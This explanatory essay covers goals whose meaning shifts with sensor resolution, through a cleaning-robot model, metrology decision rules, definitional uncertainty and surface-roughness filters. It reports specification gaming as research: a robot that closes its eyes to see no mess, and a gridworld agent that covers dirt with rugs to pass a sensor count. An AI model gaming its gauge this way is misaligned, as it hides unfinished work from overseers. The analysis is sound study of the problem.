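# Goals whose meaning depends on how finely an agent can perceive

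## When a goal depends on what its holder can tell apart

A resolution-dependent objective is a goal that, with the same wording, selects different outcomes when the resolution of whoever pursues or checks it changes. Resolution here means the smallest difference a system can detect, through its sensors or its model of the world. Many everyday instructions rely on a resolution that nobody wrote down. "Wash the glasses until they are clean" works between two people because their eyes are about equally good, so a glass that looks clean to one will usually look clean to the other. If one of them has a microscope, they may never agree that a glass is clean. Engineers face the same problem when they define a machine's goal by what the machine detects and later fit a better detector.

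### A robot that cleans until it detects no dirt

Suppose that a cleaning robot has the instruction to continue until it detects no dirt. Let c be the dirt on the floor, in milligrams per square metre, starting at 1,000. The robot removes dirt at a rate k = 0.5 per minute, which means that at any moment it is clearing half of whatever is present per minute. Meanwhile fresh dust settles at 0.25 mg per square metre per minute. The change in c is what arrives minus what leaves:

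dc/dt = 0.25 − 0.5c

The two terms balance at c = 0.5. Above that level the robot removes more than arrives and c falls, but the surplus shrinks as c gets close to 0.5, so the dirt approaches that level without ever reaching it. With the starting value of 1,000, the equation has the solution

c(t) = 0.5 + 999.5 e^(−0.5t)

The robot's sensor has a detection limit L, the smallest amount of dirt that it can reliably distinguish from none. The robot stops when c has fallen to L, and solving c(t) = L for the time gives

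t = 2 ln(999.5 / (L − 0.5))

For L = 10, the fraction is 999.5/9.5, or about 105, and the robot stops after about 9.3 minutes. For L = 1, it is 999.5/0.5 = 1,999, and the robot stops after about 15.2 minutes. For L = 0.1, the denominator is negative and the equation has no solution, so the robot cleans until its battery dies. Repeating the calculation for a sealed room, where no fresh dust arrives, shows why the robot never stops.

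| Detection limit (mg per m²) | Stopping time with fresh dust | Stopping time in a sealed room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 min | 9.2 min |
| 1 | 15.2 min | 13.8 min |
| 0.6 | 18.4 min | 14.8 min |
| 0.1 | never | 18.4 min |

In the sealed room, each tenfold improvement in the sensor adds 4.6 minutes to the stopping time, but the robot can always carry out the instruction. With dust, the stopping time grows without bound as L falls towards 0.5, and below 0.5 the task is impossible. The behaviour of the two cruder sensors shows no sign of this.

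Drug manufacturers face a version of this problem when they clean equipment between products. *Validation of Cleaning Processes* (1993), the US Food and Drug Administration's guide for its inspectors, points out that a test which finds no residue shows only that any residue is below the method's detection limit. The agency sets no residue limit of its own. It asks each firm to set one that is "practical, achievable, and verifiable" and to state how sensitive its test is. It expects no detergent to remain, but adds in brackets that a very low level is acceptable with ultra-sensitive methods. Without that exception, a factory could pass one year and fail the next just because its laboratory had a more sensitive instrument.

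FDA also objects to firms that "test until clean", resampling the equipment until a result passes, because the earlier failures are evidence of residue. A real robot with a limit of 0.1 might well stop because it kept testing until a reading passed. Sensor readings fluctuate, so a machine that checks every second will probably get a blank reading sooner or later, even if the floor is no cleaner than before.

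### Cells and refinement

Logicians describe limited perception by grouping all possible states of the world into cells, where two states share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, give the example of a camera looking at a surface that may be in any of six conditions, w0 to w5. The camera can distinguish only two groups, {w0, w1, w2} and {w3, w4, w5}. A firmware upgrade then lets it separate w2 from w0 and w1, so the first cell splits into {w0, w1} and {w2}. A change like this, after which every new cell lies wholly inside an old one, is a refinement. The reverse change, as when rain blurs a sensor and cells merge, is a coarsening.

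An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to give them equal probability. Kostka and Chudziak prove that any set of probabilities that met this requirement before a refinement still meets it afterwards, so the agent can keep its beliefs unchanged.

A goal has no such protection if it picks out a cell by description. "No dirt detected" refers to whichever cell contains the perfectly clean floor. That cell holds every floor from 0 to 10 mg under the crude sensor, 0 to 1 mg under the better one, and 0 to 0.1 mg under the best. The set of acceptable floors therefore shrinks by a factor of a hundred, even though the description stays the same. If the owner had instead listed the acceptable states, as "any floor between 0 and 10 mg", splitting the cell would not have changed the goal.

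### What a refinement can do to a goal

The robot with the best sensor can no longer reach its goal. The goal cell now ends at 0.1 mg of dirt, but the robot can't get any floor down to 0.5 mg.

A goal can also stay reachable while the outcome it ranks best changes with the sensor. Suppose the owner divides the floor into 100 one-square-metre tiles and asks for as few dirty tiles as possible. One cleaning route leaves three tiles in a corner at 40 mg and the other 97 at 0.6 mg. Another leaves every tile at 5 mg. A sensor with a detection limit of 10 mg finds three dirty tiles after the first route and none after the second, so the second route wins. A sensor with a limit of 1 mg finds three dirty tiles after the first route and 100 after the second, so the first route wins. Both sensors report correctly. Here the more sensitive one selects the route that leaves less dirt in total (about 178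 mg against 500 mg), but different numbers would give the opposite result, because a count of dirty tiles ignores how dirty each one is.

The remaining possibility is that the goal doesn't specify how to value the new pieces. Poh and Horvitz (2013) give an example in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*. A host must choose between holding a party outdoors or indoors, with a 0.4 chance of rain, and rates each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Outdoors is worth 0 in rain and 1 in sun, which averages 0.60. Indoors is worth 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sun, which averages 0.61, so the host chooses indoors. The host then notices that "rain" covers both downpour and drizzle, each with a chance of 0.2. The old ratings have no entry for drizzle, so the host must make new ones. Outdoors is now worth 0 in a downpour and 0.10 in drizzle, while indoors is worth 0.72 in a downpour and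 0.62 in drizzle. Indoors still averages 0.61, but outdoors now averages 0.62, so the host moves the party outdoors.

The host could have let both kinds of rain inherit the old rating. Inheritance always yields an answer and reproduces the old choice exactly, but the host would then ignore the new distinction and treat drizzle as a downpour for good. The old goal did not settle whether the two deserve the same rating. The economist Franz Dietrich reaches a similar limit in the theory of rational choice. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) models an agent whose outcomes are groupings of finer, objective ones, and who has utilities only for the groupings it currently conceives. When the agent's awareness changes, Dietrich's rule lets it rescale and shift the utilities of the outcomes that survive, using the same formula for all of them. If an outcome has just split in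 two, the rule supplies no utilities for the new outcomes.

An observer who watches the robot with the crude sensor stop at 9.3 minutes cannot tell whether its goal was "no dirt" or "at most 10 mg", since both produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the general point with a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its behaviour fits the goal of eating that piece, of eating any cheese, and of no longer being hungry. They find it very hard in general to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, unless somebody has defined both precisely. A better sensor would show which goal the robot has, but only once the robot is already acting on it.

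### Goals stated on the world itself

An instruction can instead be about the floor itself, such as reducing the dirt to 10 mg per square metre or less. The floor meets this target after 9.3 minutes, whatever sensor the robot carries. A poor sensor may make the robot stop too early or too late, and a better one reduces the error. The sensor's imperfection affects only whether the robot can confirm success. Engineers therefore distinguish tolerance (how much dirt may remain) from measurement uncertainty (how far the reading may be off).

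For goals of this kind, better perception should not make the agent worse off. Suppose one more cleaning pass carries a penalty of 1, leaving the floor dirty carries a penalty of 3, and the floor is dirty with probability one half. Without a sensor, the robot does best to make the pass, for a penalty of 1, since skipping it would average 1.5. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, the robot can skip the pass when the sensor reads clean. The chance of dirt is then 0.2 and the expected penalty is 0.6, which lowers the overall average to 0.8. A perfect sensor lowers it to 0.5. A useless sensor would leave it at 1, because the robot can ignore the reading.

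In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that costless evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. The agent's choices must not alter the probabilities of the states it is learning about, the agent must be consistent over time, and its probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. The theorem can fail when there are several agents, because the others may react to one agent having learned something. Its conditions still hold widely enough to make it a useful contrast with the robot's case. The robot with the best sensor meets all of them, but it ends up worse off because the new sensor changed what counts as success, which Good's theorem assumes is fixed.

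London and Mohseni also prove a companion theorem about refining one's values. Splitting a coarse option into finer ones and reconsidering their worth has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. One condition is that the option's current value equals the average value the agent expects to give it after the split. The party host did not meet this condition. If the host had rated rain outdoors at 0.05 from the start, midway between 0 and 0.10, outdoors would have scored 0.62 both times and the choice would not have changed. The theorem is encouraging for an agent that has values to consult when it encounters a new distinction, but a robot that holds only the phrase "no dirt" has nothing further to consult.

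Designers write goals in terms of sensor readings mostly because the machine has nothing else to go on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which introduced the cleaning robot as an example in AI safety, describes a robot whose task is to get an office clean but which can check the office only through imperfect perception. Designers therefore reward it according to whether it sees any messes, and it can collect the reward by closing its eyes. Doing so coarsens the robot's own perception, merging every state of the office into a single cell with no visible mess. In principle, some reward defined on actions and observations always matches the true objective exactly, but its dependencies are often too long and complicated for anyone to use it.

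### Agent, model and gauge

The robot uses a single sensor both to guide its cleaning and to determine when it has finished. The gauge is whatever determines whether an agent has met its goal, and it may be an instrument, a reward function, a human judge or an answer key. If an inspector with a separate instrument judges the floor instead, the agent's senses and the gauge can improve at different times, and the result depends on which one improves. If the inspector's limit is 1 while the robot's stays at 10, the robot stops after 9.3 minutes, but the floor fails and would need another 5.9 minutes of cleaning to pass. If the robot's limit is 0.1 while the inspector's stays at 10, the robot keeps cleaning indefinitely, even though the floor would have passed after 9.3 minutes.

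The agent's model of the world can sharpen while both instruments stay as they are. A robot that learns the rate at which dust settles can work out the floor of 0.5 mg for itself. Its sensor reads as before, but it now knows that a limit of 0.1 is hopeless. Models can also split categories without any new observation. The philosopher Chloé de Canson describes the growth of awareness as an increase in one's "capacity of discernment". In an example from de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, somebody wondering whether a wrapped book contains poems comes to consider that poems may be in verse or in prose. The book is still wrapped, yet one cell has become two. (A model may also give way to an entirely different one, which alignment researchers call an ontological crisis.)

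An AI model's perception can become finer without its user asking for the change. Anthropic scales down large images before its Claude models process them. The longest side can be up to 1,568 pixels for most of these models and 2,576 for Claude 4.7 and later, where the higher limit applies automatically. In a sufficiently detailed photograph of a wall panel 2.5 metres long, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres at the lower limit and just under 1 millimetre at the higher one. A builder's standing instruction to flag every visible crack may therefore produce a longer list after a switch to a newer model, even though the wall and the instruction are the same.

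A further problem arises when a gauge detects less detail than the agent it scores. Osei (2026) isolates this problem in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a very small simulation of a 25-square grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or drop a rug over it. A simple sensor scores the agent by counting the squares that do not register as dirty. The sensor cannot distinguish a rug over dirt from bare floor, but the agent's own input has a separate code for covered dirt. After training on the sensor's count alone, the agent scored 23 out of 24 and disposed of nothing.

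Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning to its training. The new agent also scored 23, used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. The result comes from one fixed layout, so it is little evidence of how well the remedy would work in others. But the penalties make the score depend on distinctions that the agent could already make and the sensor could not. A sensor that could see through rugs would have added only one of these, the distinction between covered dirt and removed dirt. The agent could still pick up a patch and never deliver it, because the square it came from would read as empty either way.

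## A machined part and its gauge

A workshop drawing gives the diameter of a shaft as 20.000 ± 0.010 mm, so any diameter from 19.990 to 20.010 mm is acceptable. The drawing names no instrument, and the limits are the same whether the machinist checks the shaft with an old hand micrometer or a laboratory's measuring machine. The cleaning robot's instruction had no such limits. Even with limits, though, whoever accepts or rejects each shaft has to rely on a reading.

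Metrology, the science of measurement, keeps the requirement on the part separate from the reading on the instrument. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology explains how to do this in *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), known as JCGM 106.

### Two intervals

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, here the shaft's diameter. The tolerance interval, from 19.990 to 20.010 mm, contains the permitted values of the diameter itself. The inspector can't observe the diameter directly and sees only the micrometer reading, which also depends on the temperature of the steel and how well the instrument is calibrated.

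The acceptance interval is the range of readings for which the inspector accepts the shaft. Its limits can be at, inside or outside the tolerance limits. The gap between a tolerance limit and the matching acceptance limit is a guard band. A decision rule is a documented rule for how the inspector accounts for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The committee treats the choice of tolerance and acceptance intervals as a matter of business or policy, and its guide gives the calculation that connects them.

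### From a reading to a probability

Each reading has a standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. The expanded uncertainty U is 2u. If those values follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of them lie within U of the reading.

The probability that an item conforms is the part of the curve that lies inside the tolerance interval. For a reading y and tolerance limits TL and TU, it is

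p = Φ((TU − y)/u) − Φ((TL − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Half of the distribution lies below the mean itself, so Φ(0) = 0.5. The formula assumes that the inspector knew very little about the item before measuring it.

OIML's guide applies the formula to a sample of motor oil. Oil of SAE Grade 40 must have a viscosity between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s at 100 °C. A laboratory measures 13.6, with u = 1.8. The upper limit is 2.7 above the reading, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the lower limit is 1.1 below it, or about 0.6 standard deviations. This gives

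p = Φ(1.5) − Φ(−0.6) = 0.93 − 0.27 = 0.66

The reading lies inside the permitted range, but there is still about one chance in three that the oil is out of grade. If an instrument with half the uncertainty gave the same reading, the probability that it is in grade would be 89 per cent, and halving the uncertainty again would raise it to 99 per cent. The laboratory's confidence changes across the three cases, but the oil and the definition of the grade stay the same.

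The measurement capability index, Cm, compares the width of the tolerance interval, T, with the uncertainty of the measurement:

Cm = T/(4u) = T/(2U)

For the motor oil, T is 3.8 and U is 3.6, so Cm is about 0.53. The instrument is too coarse for the job. Even a reading of 14.4, the middle of the range, would give only a 71 per cent probability that the oil conforms.

### One shaft, two gauges

Suppose the workshop leaves a guard band of width U inside each tolerance limit. With a gauge whose U is 0.004 mm, readings from 19.994 to 20.006 mm pass. T is 0.020 mm, so Cm is 0.020/0.008 = 2.5. With a better gauge, whose U is 0.001 mm, readings from 19.991 to 20.009 mm pass and Cm is 10. A wider range of readings passes, but the drawing still permits the same diameters.

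The guard band limits the risk of accepting a bad shaft. A reading of 20.006 mm on the cruder gauge is 0.004 mm below the tolerance limit, which is two standard deviations for that gauge. In a normal distribution, 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so there is a 2.3 per cent chance that the shaft is too thick. The risk is the same for a reading of 20.009 mm on the better gauge, which is also two standard deviations from the limit, and it is lower for readings further inside the interval.

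The two gauges therefore protect the buyer about equally well, and the better one mainly helps the seller. The table gives the chance that a shaft of known diameter passes, assuming readings are normally distributed around the true value.

| True diameter | Within tolerance? | Chance of passing, U = 0.004 mm | Chance of passing, U = 0.001 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.007 mm | yes | 31% | over 99.9% |
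| 20.009 mm | yes | 7% | 50% |
| 20.011 mm | no | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The verdict on a particular shaft still depends on the gauge, but the gauge can't change which verdict is correct. A better gauge gives the correct verdict more often.

Workshops often express how good a gauge must be as a ratio such as 4:1. OIML warns that such rules are sometimes ambiguous or incomplete. If 4:1 means that Cm must be at least 4, the shaft needs a gauge with U no greater than 0.0025 mm. If it means that the full tolerance must be at least four times U, U can be as large as 0.005 mm. If it means that the tolerance must be at least four times u, U can be as large as 0.010 mm.

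The word "accuracy" can also be ambiguous. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, gives the example of a scale that must weigh loads of up to 4 kg "with an accuracy of 0.1 kg". The figure could refer to the scale's error, the smallest step on its display or its measurement uncertainty.

### The default rule and its revision

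A supplier and a customer who haven't agreed on another rule can use ISO 14253-1, an international standard for machined parts. When JCGM 106 appeared in 2012, the default in ISO 14253-1 was the guard band of U that the workshop used above, with its maximum risk of 2.3 per cent.

The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), instead requires at least a 95 per cent probability that the part conforms. Before the change took effect, Shakarji and Phillips showed in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* that it would shrink the guard band to 82.5 per cent of U in most cases. For the cruder of the two gauges, the upper acceptance limit moves from 20.006 to about 20.0067 mm. Some shafts that failed under the old default therefore pass under the new one, even though the drawing and the gauge are unchanged.

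ISO changed the rule to keep the risk constant however large the uncertainty is compared with the tolerance. The old rule did not quite do this. Under it, with a very poor gauge whose U is 0.010 mm, the two guard bands meet in the middle and only a reading of exactly 20.000 mm passes. The true diameter then has a 2.3 per cent chance of being too large and the same chance of being too small, so the total risk is about 4.5 per cent. The new rule accepts readings from 19.999 to 20.001 mm on this gauge, with a risk of 5 per cent at either end. If U is much above 0.010 mm, no reading can pass. Proving that a shaft conforms therefore becomes impossible when the gauge is too poor, unlike the cleaning robot's task, which became impossible when its sensor was too good.

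ISO defines an uncertainty zone, the range of readings in which an inspector can prove neither that a part conforms nor that it doesn't. If both proofs require 95 per cent probability, the zone around the shaft's upper limit runs from about 20.0067 to 20.0133 mm for the cruder gauge, and from 20.0092 to 20.0108 mm for the better one. A supplier who has to prove that a part conforms must treat a reading in this zone as a failure, while a customer who has to prove that it doesn't conform must treat the same reading as a pass. A better gauge narrows the zone, so the two sides have fewer parts to dispute.

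By design, ISO's rule does not use what the inspector already knew about the parts, though this can matter a great deal. Suppose a wrongly set machine produces shafts averaging 20.012 mm with a standard deviation of 0.002 mm. The cruder gauge also has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm. If it reads 20.006 mm, the best estimate of the diameter is midway between the reading and the machine's average, at 20.009 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 mm. The chance that this shaft is too thick is 24 per cent, about ten times the figure given for the old default. A supplier who measures a shaft repeatedly until a reading passes also makes that figure unreliable.

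ISO confirmed the 2017 edition in 2023, and it remains current. JCGM 106 is still in its 2012 edition. JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology 28th Meeting* (2026), the report of a January meeting, gives priority to other parts of the committee's guidance. ISO/IEC also published JCGM 106 as *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which came up for periodic review in April 2026.

### Consumer's and producer's risk

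An inspector can mistakenly accept an item that doesn't conform or reject one that does. The probability of the first mistake is called consumer's risk, because the consumer is usually the one harmed, and the probability of the second is called producer's risk, because the producer then can't sell the item. Either risk can refer to a single item that the inspector has already measured, like the 2.3 per cent for the shaft, or to an item chosen at random from a production line.

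OIML's guide illustrates the second case with a supplier of resistors. Each resistor must have a resistance within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The resistances the machine produces have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10 per cent of the resistors fall outside the limits. The supplier tests every resistor with an ohmmeter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, and accepts readings within 0.18 ohms of the target. Of 100 resistors, 90 conform, and the supplier accepts 83 of these and rejects 7. Of the 10 that don't conform, it rejects 9 and accepts 1. About 99 per cent of the accepted resistors therefore conform, as do about 44 per cent of the rejected ones.

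Moving the acceptance limits inwards would reduce the consumer's risk but raise the producer's. A better instrument can reduce both. Suppose the supplier bought an ohmmeter with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 ohms and kept the guard band at the same fraction of U. Out of every 1,000 resistors, the supplier would ship about 3 bad ones instead of 10, and scrap about 13 good ones instead of 70. Good's theorem predicts this sort of benefit. The guide leaves the supplier to decide whether it would justify the price of the ohmmeter.

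### Speed limits and better cameras

The workshop's guard bands lie inside the tolerance limits because accepting a bad part is the worse mistake. Where a wrongful rejection is worse, the guard band goes outside them. The guide's example is a police radar on a road with a limit of 100 km/h, where the radar's standard uncertainty is 2 per cent of the speed it reads. The police must be at least 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket.

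A normal distribution has 99.9 per cent of its values above the point 3.09 standard deviations below its mean. The lowest reading v that justifies a ticket must therefore lie 3.09 standard deviations above the limit:

v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02v

v = 100/(1 − 0.0618) ≈ 107 km/h

If the police buy a radar with an uncertainty of 1 per cent and keep the same standard of proof, the threshold falls to 100/(1 − 0.0309), or about 103 km/h. A driver whose true speed is 105 km/h has about a 17 per cent chance of a ticket with the old radar and about 97 per cent with the new one.

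The law never allowed anyone to drive at 105 km/h. Drivers had that slack only because the police couldn't prove the offence, and they lose it when the radar becomes more precise, even though the speed limit and standard of proof stay the same. The legislature's goal that cars travel at no more than 100 km/h doesn't depend on the radar. A driver's goal of avoiding tickets does depend on it, since the same words now require a lower speed, and so does an instruction to the police to ticket every driver they can prove was speeding.

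The shift has an end point. As the radar improves, the threshold approaches 100 km/h but can't go below it, just as the shaft's upper acceptance limit approaches 20.010 mm. Someone who wanted to know how drivers would fare with a perfect radar could look up the speed limit, whereas the robot's owner had no equivalent number.

### Fixing the uncertainty instead

A simpler rule is to accept every reading within the tolerance limits. Metrologists call this simple acceptance. They also call it shared risk, because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. The shaft passes if its reading is anywhere from 19.990 to 20.010 mm, whichever gauge the inspector uses. When the reading is exactly at a tolerance limit, the decision has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, even with an excellent gauge.

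To keep the risk tolerable, the two parties normally agree on a maximum uncertainty as well. In an example in OIML's guide, from the official testing of measuring instruments, an instrument passes if its measured error is no greater than the maximum permissible error and U for that measurement is no greater than a third of that maximum. This means Cm must be at least 3. For the shaft, the same condition would mean a U of at most 0.0033 mm. An inspector could not use the cruder gauge, and the acceptance limits would stay the same with any better one.

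UKAS regards some such condition as essential, and calls a decision that ignores uncertainty "worthless". Yet many published test standards include no decision rule, and many do not mention measurement uncertainty. UKAS suggests that the laboratory and its customer agree on the missing condition before testing. For instance, if a standard gives only error limits of ±0.6 °C, they might agree that U must be no greater than 0.10 °C, which in effect adds a resolution that the standard lacks.

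A strict cap on uncertainty can also rule out safe decisions. Under a conventional 4:1 rule, an inspector cannot use a gauge that falls below that ratio, even for a shaft that reads 20.000 mm. Shakarji and Phillips describe a proposed extension to an American standard that would let the inspector accept or reject a part despite a poor ratio, if the reading lies far enough from the limit that the risk is no greater than under the conventional rule.

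Under simple acceptance, a better instrument leaves the acceptance interval unchanged but changes how often items near the limit pass. UKAS gives the example of a vehicle that may weigh at most 2,200 kg and must be weighed with a U of at most 100 kg. If U is 100 kg, a vehicle that weighs 2,250 kg passes about 16 per cent of the time, but if U is 20 kg, it almost never passes. Owners of overloaded vehicles therefore lose slack when the scale improves, as speeding drivers do. The owner of a vehicle that weighs 2,150 kg gains, because its chance of failing drops from about 16 per cent to almost zero.

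This even-handedness makes simple acceptance a poor rule for speeding tickets. If the police ticketed every reading of 100 km/h or more, a driver at a lawful 99 km/h would have about a 31 per cent chance of a ticket with the 2 per cent radar, and 16 per cent with the better one. The threshold would stay fixed, but the risk to innocent drivers would depend on the radar's precision. With a guard band, the police instead adjust the threshold to suit the radar, which keeps the standard of proof constant. They could keep both constant only if the radar were perfect.

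Some electrical testing laboratories leave uncertainty out of the decision. They use instruments with specified maximum errors, control the temperature and humidity, follow documented procedures and employ competent staff, then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. Their rule contains no figure for U, but their choice of equipment and conditions serves much the same purpose by limiting uncertainty beforehand.

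### What the method requires

The procedures in OIML's guide apply when three conditions are met. The permitted values must form an interval with one or two tolerance limits. The inspector must be able to measure the property and express the result as a probability distribution, or at least as a best estimate with a range around it. The item's conformity must depend on a single quantity, defined in enough detail to have what the guide calls "an essentially unique true value".

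The cleaning robot's instruction does not meet the first of these requirements. The committee acknowledges that the choice of a limit can be uncertain in food safety and environmental protection, because people may struggle to assess the consequences of a wrong decision. It treats that uncertainty as unrelated to measurement and takes the tolerance limits in its calculations as fixed.

Some tests don't produce a quantity. UKAS gives the example of a rule for classifying the smell of a sample. The laboratory must prepare the sample by a set method and keep it between 18 and 22 °C for about 20 minutes. The person who smells it must have been 99.5 per cent reliable in a daily test. These requirements control the conditions and the examiner, but they set no tolerance interval for the smell. If the laboratory later found an examiner with a much keener nose, the rule would not determine whether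 a faint smell nobody had noticed before belongs in the same class.

Even the shaft may not meet the requirement of a unique true value. "The diameter" is a single number only if the shaft is round. Suppose it is slightly oval and measures 20.0098 mm at one angle and 20.0102 mm at another. An inspector would hardly notice the difference with a U of 0.001 mm, but with a U of 0.0001 mm would find that the shaft passes at one angle and fails at the other. If the drawing doesn't specify which diameter counts, a better gauge can't remove the definitional uncertainty that remains.

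## Sheet thickness and surface roughness

A sheet of metal poses the same problem as the oval shaft. An annex to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which OIML and six other international organisations prepared in 1993, gives an example in which the measurand is the thickness of a sheet at a specified temperature. Somebody measures the sheet at one place with a micrometer, then corrects the reading for the instrument's calibration, the temperature of the metal and the slight squashing caused by the micrometer. The result is a good estimate of the thickness at that place. Elsewhere the sheet has a slightly different thickness, which fits the definition of the measurand equally well because the definition doesn't specify a place.

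### Why a better micrometer doesn't help

Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. JCGM's vocabulary of metrology describes it as the part of the uncertainty that arises because the definition of a measurand, the quantity being measured, contains limited detail. It is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice for that measurand, and it changes whenever the detail in the definition changes.

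Suppose that the sheet is 2.002 mm thick on average, and that its thickness varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. The micrometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm. The two contributions are independent, so their squares add:

u = √(0.005² + 0.002²) ≈ 0.0054 mm

A micrometer ten times better brings u down to 0.0050 mm, and a perfect one would leave it there.

If the sheet's tolerance interval is 1.990 to 2.010 mm, the formula used for the motor oil gives a 92 per cent probability that the sheet conforms. The probability is 94 per cent with either the better micrometer or a perfect one. A good enough instrument could have shown whether the oil was in grade, because the oil had a single viscosity. The sheet's thickness varies, so the 94 per cent is the share of its area where the thickness is within the limits.

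Someone has to finish defining "thickness" before we can say whether the sheet passes. If it means the average over the sheet, this sheet passes. If it means the thickness at every point, the sheet fails, since about 6 per cent of it is out of tolerance. If it means the thickness at the centre, the result depends on the thickness there. A better micrometer makes each of these answers more certain, but it doesn't determine which definition to use.

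A more complete definition lowers the minimum uncertainty but doesn't remove it. OIML's guide notes that even the thickness at a given place might depend on the air pressure, the humidity, how the sheet is supported and which way up it is. The guide recommends enough detail to make the remaining definitional uncertainty negligible for the required accuracy, but says this isn't always feasible. It also warns that a loose definition can lead laboratories to report different results for what they believe is the same quantity.

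### Choosing a fuller definition

Each detail added to a definition creates more work. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses a metal rod whose length changes with temperature. A steel rod one metre long grows by about 11.5 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) for each degree Celsius. If its owner asks only for "the length", and the workshop can be anywhere from 15 to 25 °C, the request fits a range of values about 115 µm wide. If the owner asks for the length at 20 °C and the workshop has a thermometer good to 0.1 °C, the range shrinks to 1 or 2 µm. But the workshop now has to measure temperature as well, and that temperature also has to be defined, for example as the temperature at the rod's surface or in its middle.

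Mari also considers a bore, the hole in a machined part, which has no single diameter for the same reason as the oval shaft. Better machining can make the hole rounder, but fine enough observation would still show differences due to the atoms in the metal. An engineer could define the diameter as the largest, smallest or average distance across the hole, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer one. Mari suggests choosing the definition according to the purpose. If a piston has to pass through a cylinder, the engineer can compare the smallest distance across the cylinder with the largest across the piston. If the cylinder's is greater, the piston should pass, and anybody can check this by trying it.

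Chip manufacturers have the same difficulty with the width of a chip's lines. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, asks whether a line's width is its width at the top, at the bottom or some kind of average. It says that a measurand defined too loosely "admits a range of correct values". Different instruments may average differently, so they can measure different quantities under the same name. For a line 40 nanometres tall whose sides lean 3 degrees from vertical, the bottom is about 4 nanometres wider than the top. If the top measures 15 nanometres and the limit is 17, whether the line passes depends on which width the limit refers to.

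### Two ways to describe a rough surface

Engineers often want to control a surface's unevenness because it affects how well parts seal, slide and hold paint. They trace the surface's height along a line to get a profile, then summarise the profile in a number. Their choice of summary determines whether that number changes when they use a better instrument.

Take a profile made of two waves. The larger rises 1 µm above the average level and falls 1 µm below it, and repeats every 500 µm. On top of it sits a ripple that rises and falls by 0.2 µm and repeats every 5 µm. At a distance x along the line, the height in micrometres is

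z = sin(2πx/500) + 0.2 sin(2πx/5)

The root-mean-square height is the square root of the average squared height. For a single wave of amplitude A it equals A/√2, which is 0.707 µm for the larger wave. An instrument too coarse to resolve the ripple reports this figure. One that resolves both waves reports

√(1²/2 + 0.2²/2) = √0.52 ≈ 0.721 µm

The ripple adds only 2 per cent, because it is low and squaring makes its contribution lower still.

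The root-mean-square slope measures the steepness of the profile. A wave of amplitude A and wavelength λ has a root-mean-square slope of √2 πA/λ, so a low wave can still be steep if it is short. The larger wave contributes √2 π/500, or 0.0089, and the ripple contributes √2 π × 0.2/5, or 0.178. Together they give 0.178, about twenty times the coarse instrument's reading.

Suppose the pattern continues, and an even better microscope shows another ripple, again a fifth as high and a hundredth as long as the one before.

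| Shortest wave resolved | Its amplitude | Root-mean-square height | Root-mean-square slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 µm | 1 µm | 0.707 µm | 0.0089 |
| 5 µm | 0.2 µm | 0.721 µm | 0.178 |
| 0.05 µm | 0.04 µm | 0.722 µm | 3.56 |

However many ripples are added, the height stays below 0.723 µm, but the slope grows about twentyfold with each one. The height converges because each ripple is lower than the last by a fixed factor, here five. The slope would converge only if the amplitude fell faster than the wavelength, which falls a hundredfold each time. On a real surface the pattern must end somewhere. The next ripple would be half a nanometre long, or about two iron atoms, and at that scale the surface is no longer clearly defined.

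A height limit of 0.75 µm gives the same result with all three instruments, but under a slope limit of 0.05 this surface passes with the first instrument and fails with the other two. Telling a polisher to make the slope as small as possible is worse, because what gets polished then depends on the instrument. With the coarse one, the polisher would flatten the long wave and get a reading of zero, but leave nearly all the actual steepness. With the second, the polisher would work on the ripple.

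The same distinction applies to the cleaning robot. As its sensors improve, the total mass of dirt it detects on a floor levels off, because smaller specks add less and less mass, but the number of dirty tiles can keep rising until every tile is counted as dirty.

### Filters on a drawing

Engineers sometimes need to control slope, for instance where friction or light scattering depends on it. They make the slope's value definite by specifying which wavelengths count. The international standards for surface texture, ISO 21920 for profiles and ISO 25178 for areas, do this with filters, which are calculations applied to the recorded heights. An S-filter removes waves shorter than a chosen length, and an L-filter removes waves longer than another. ISO 21920 also supplies default filters for drawings that specify none.

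The usual filter is Gaussian and has no sharp edge. It lets half the amplitude through at its cut-off wavelength λs. An S-filter of this kind lets through a fraction

2^(−(λs/λ)²)

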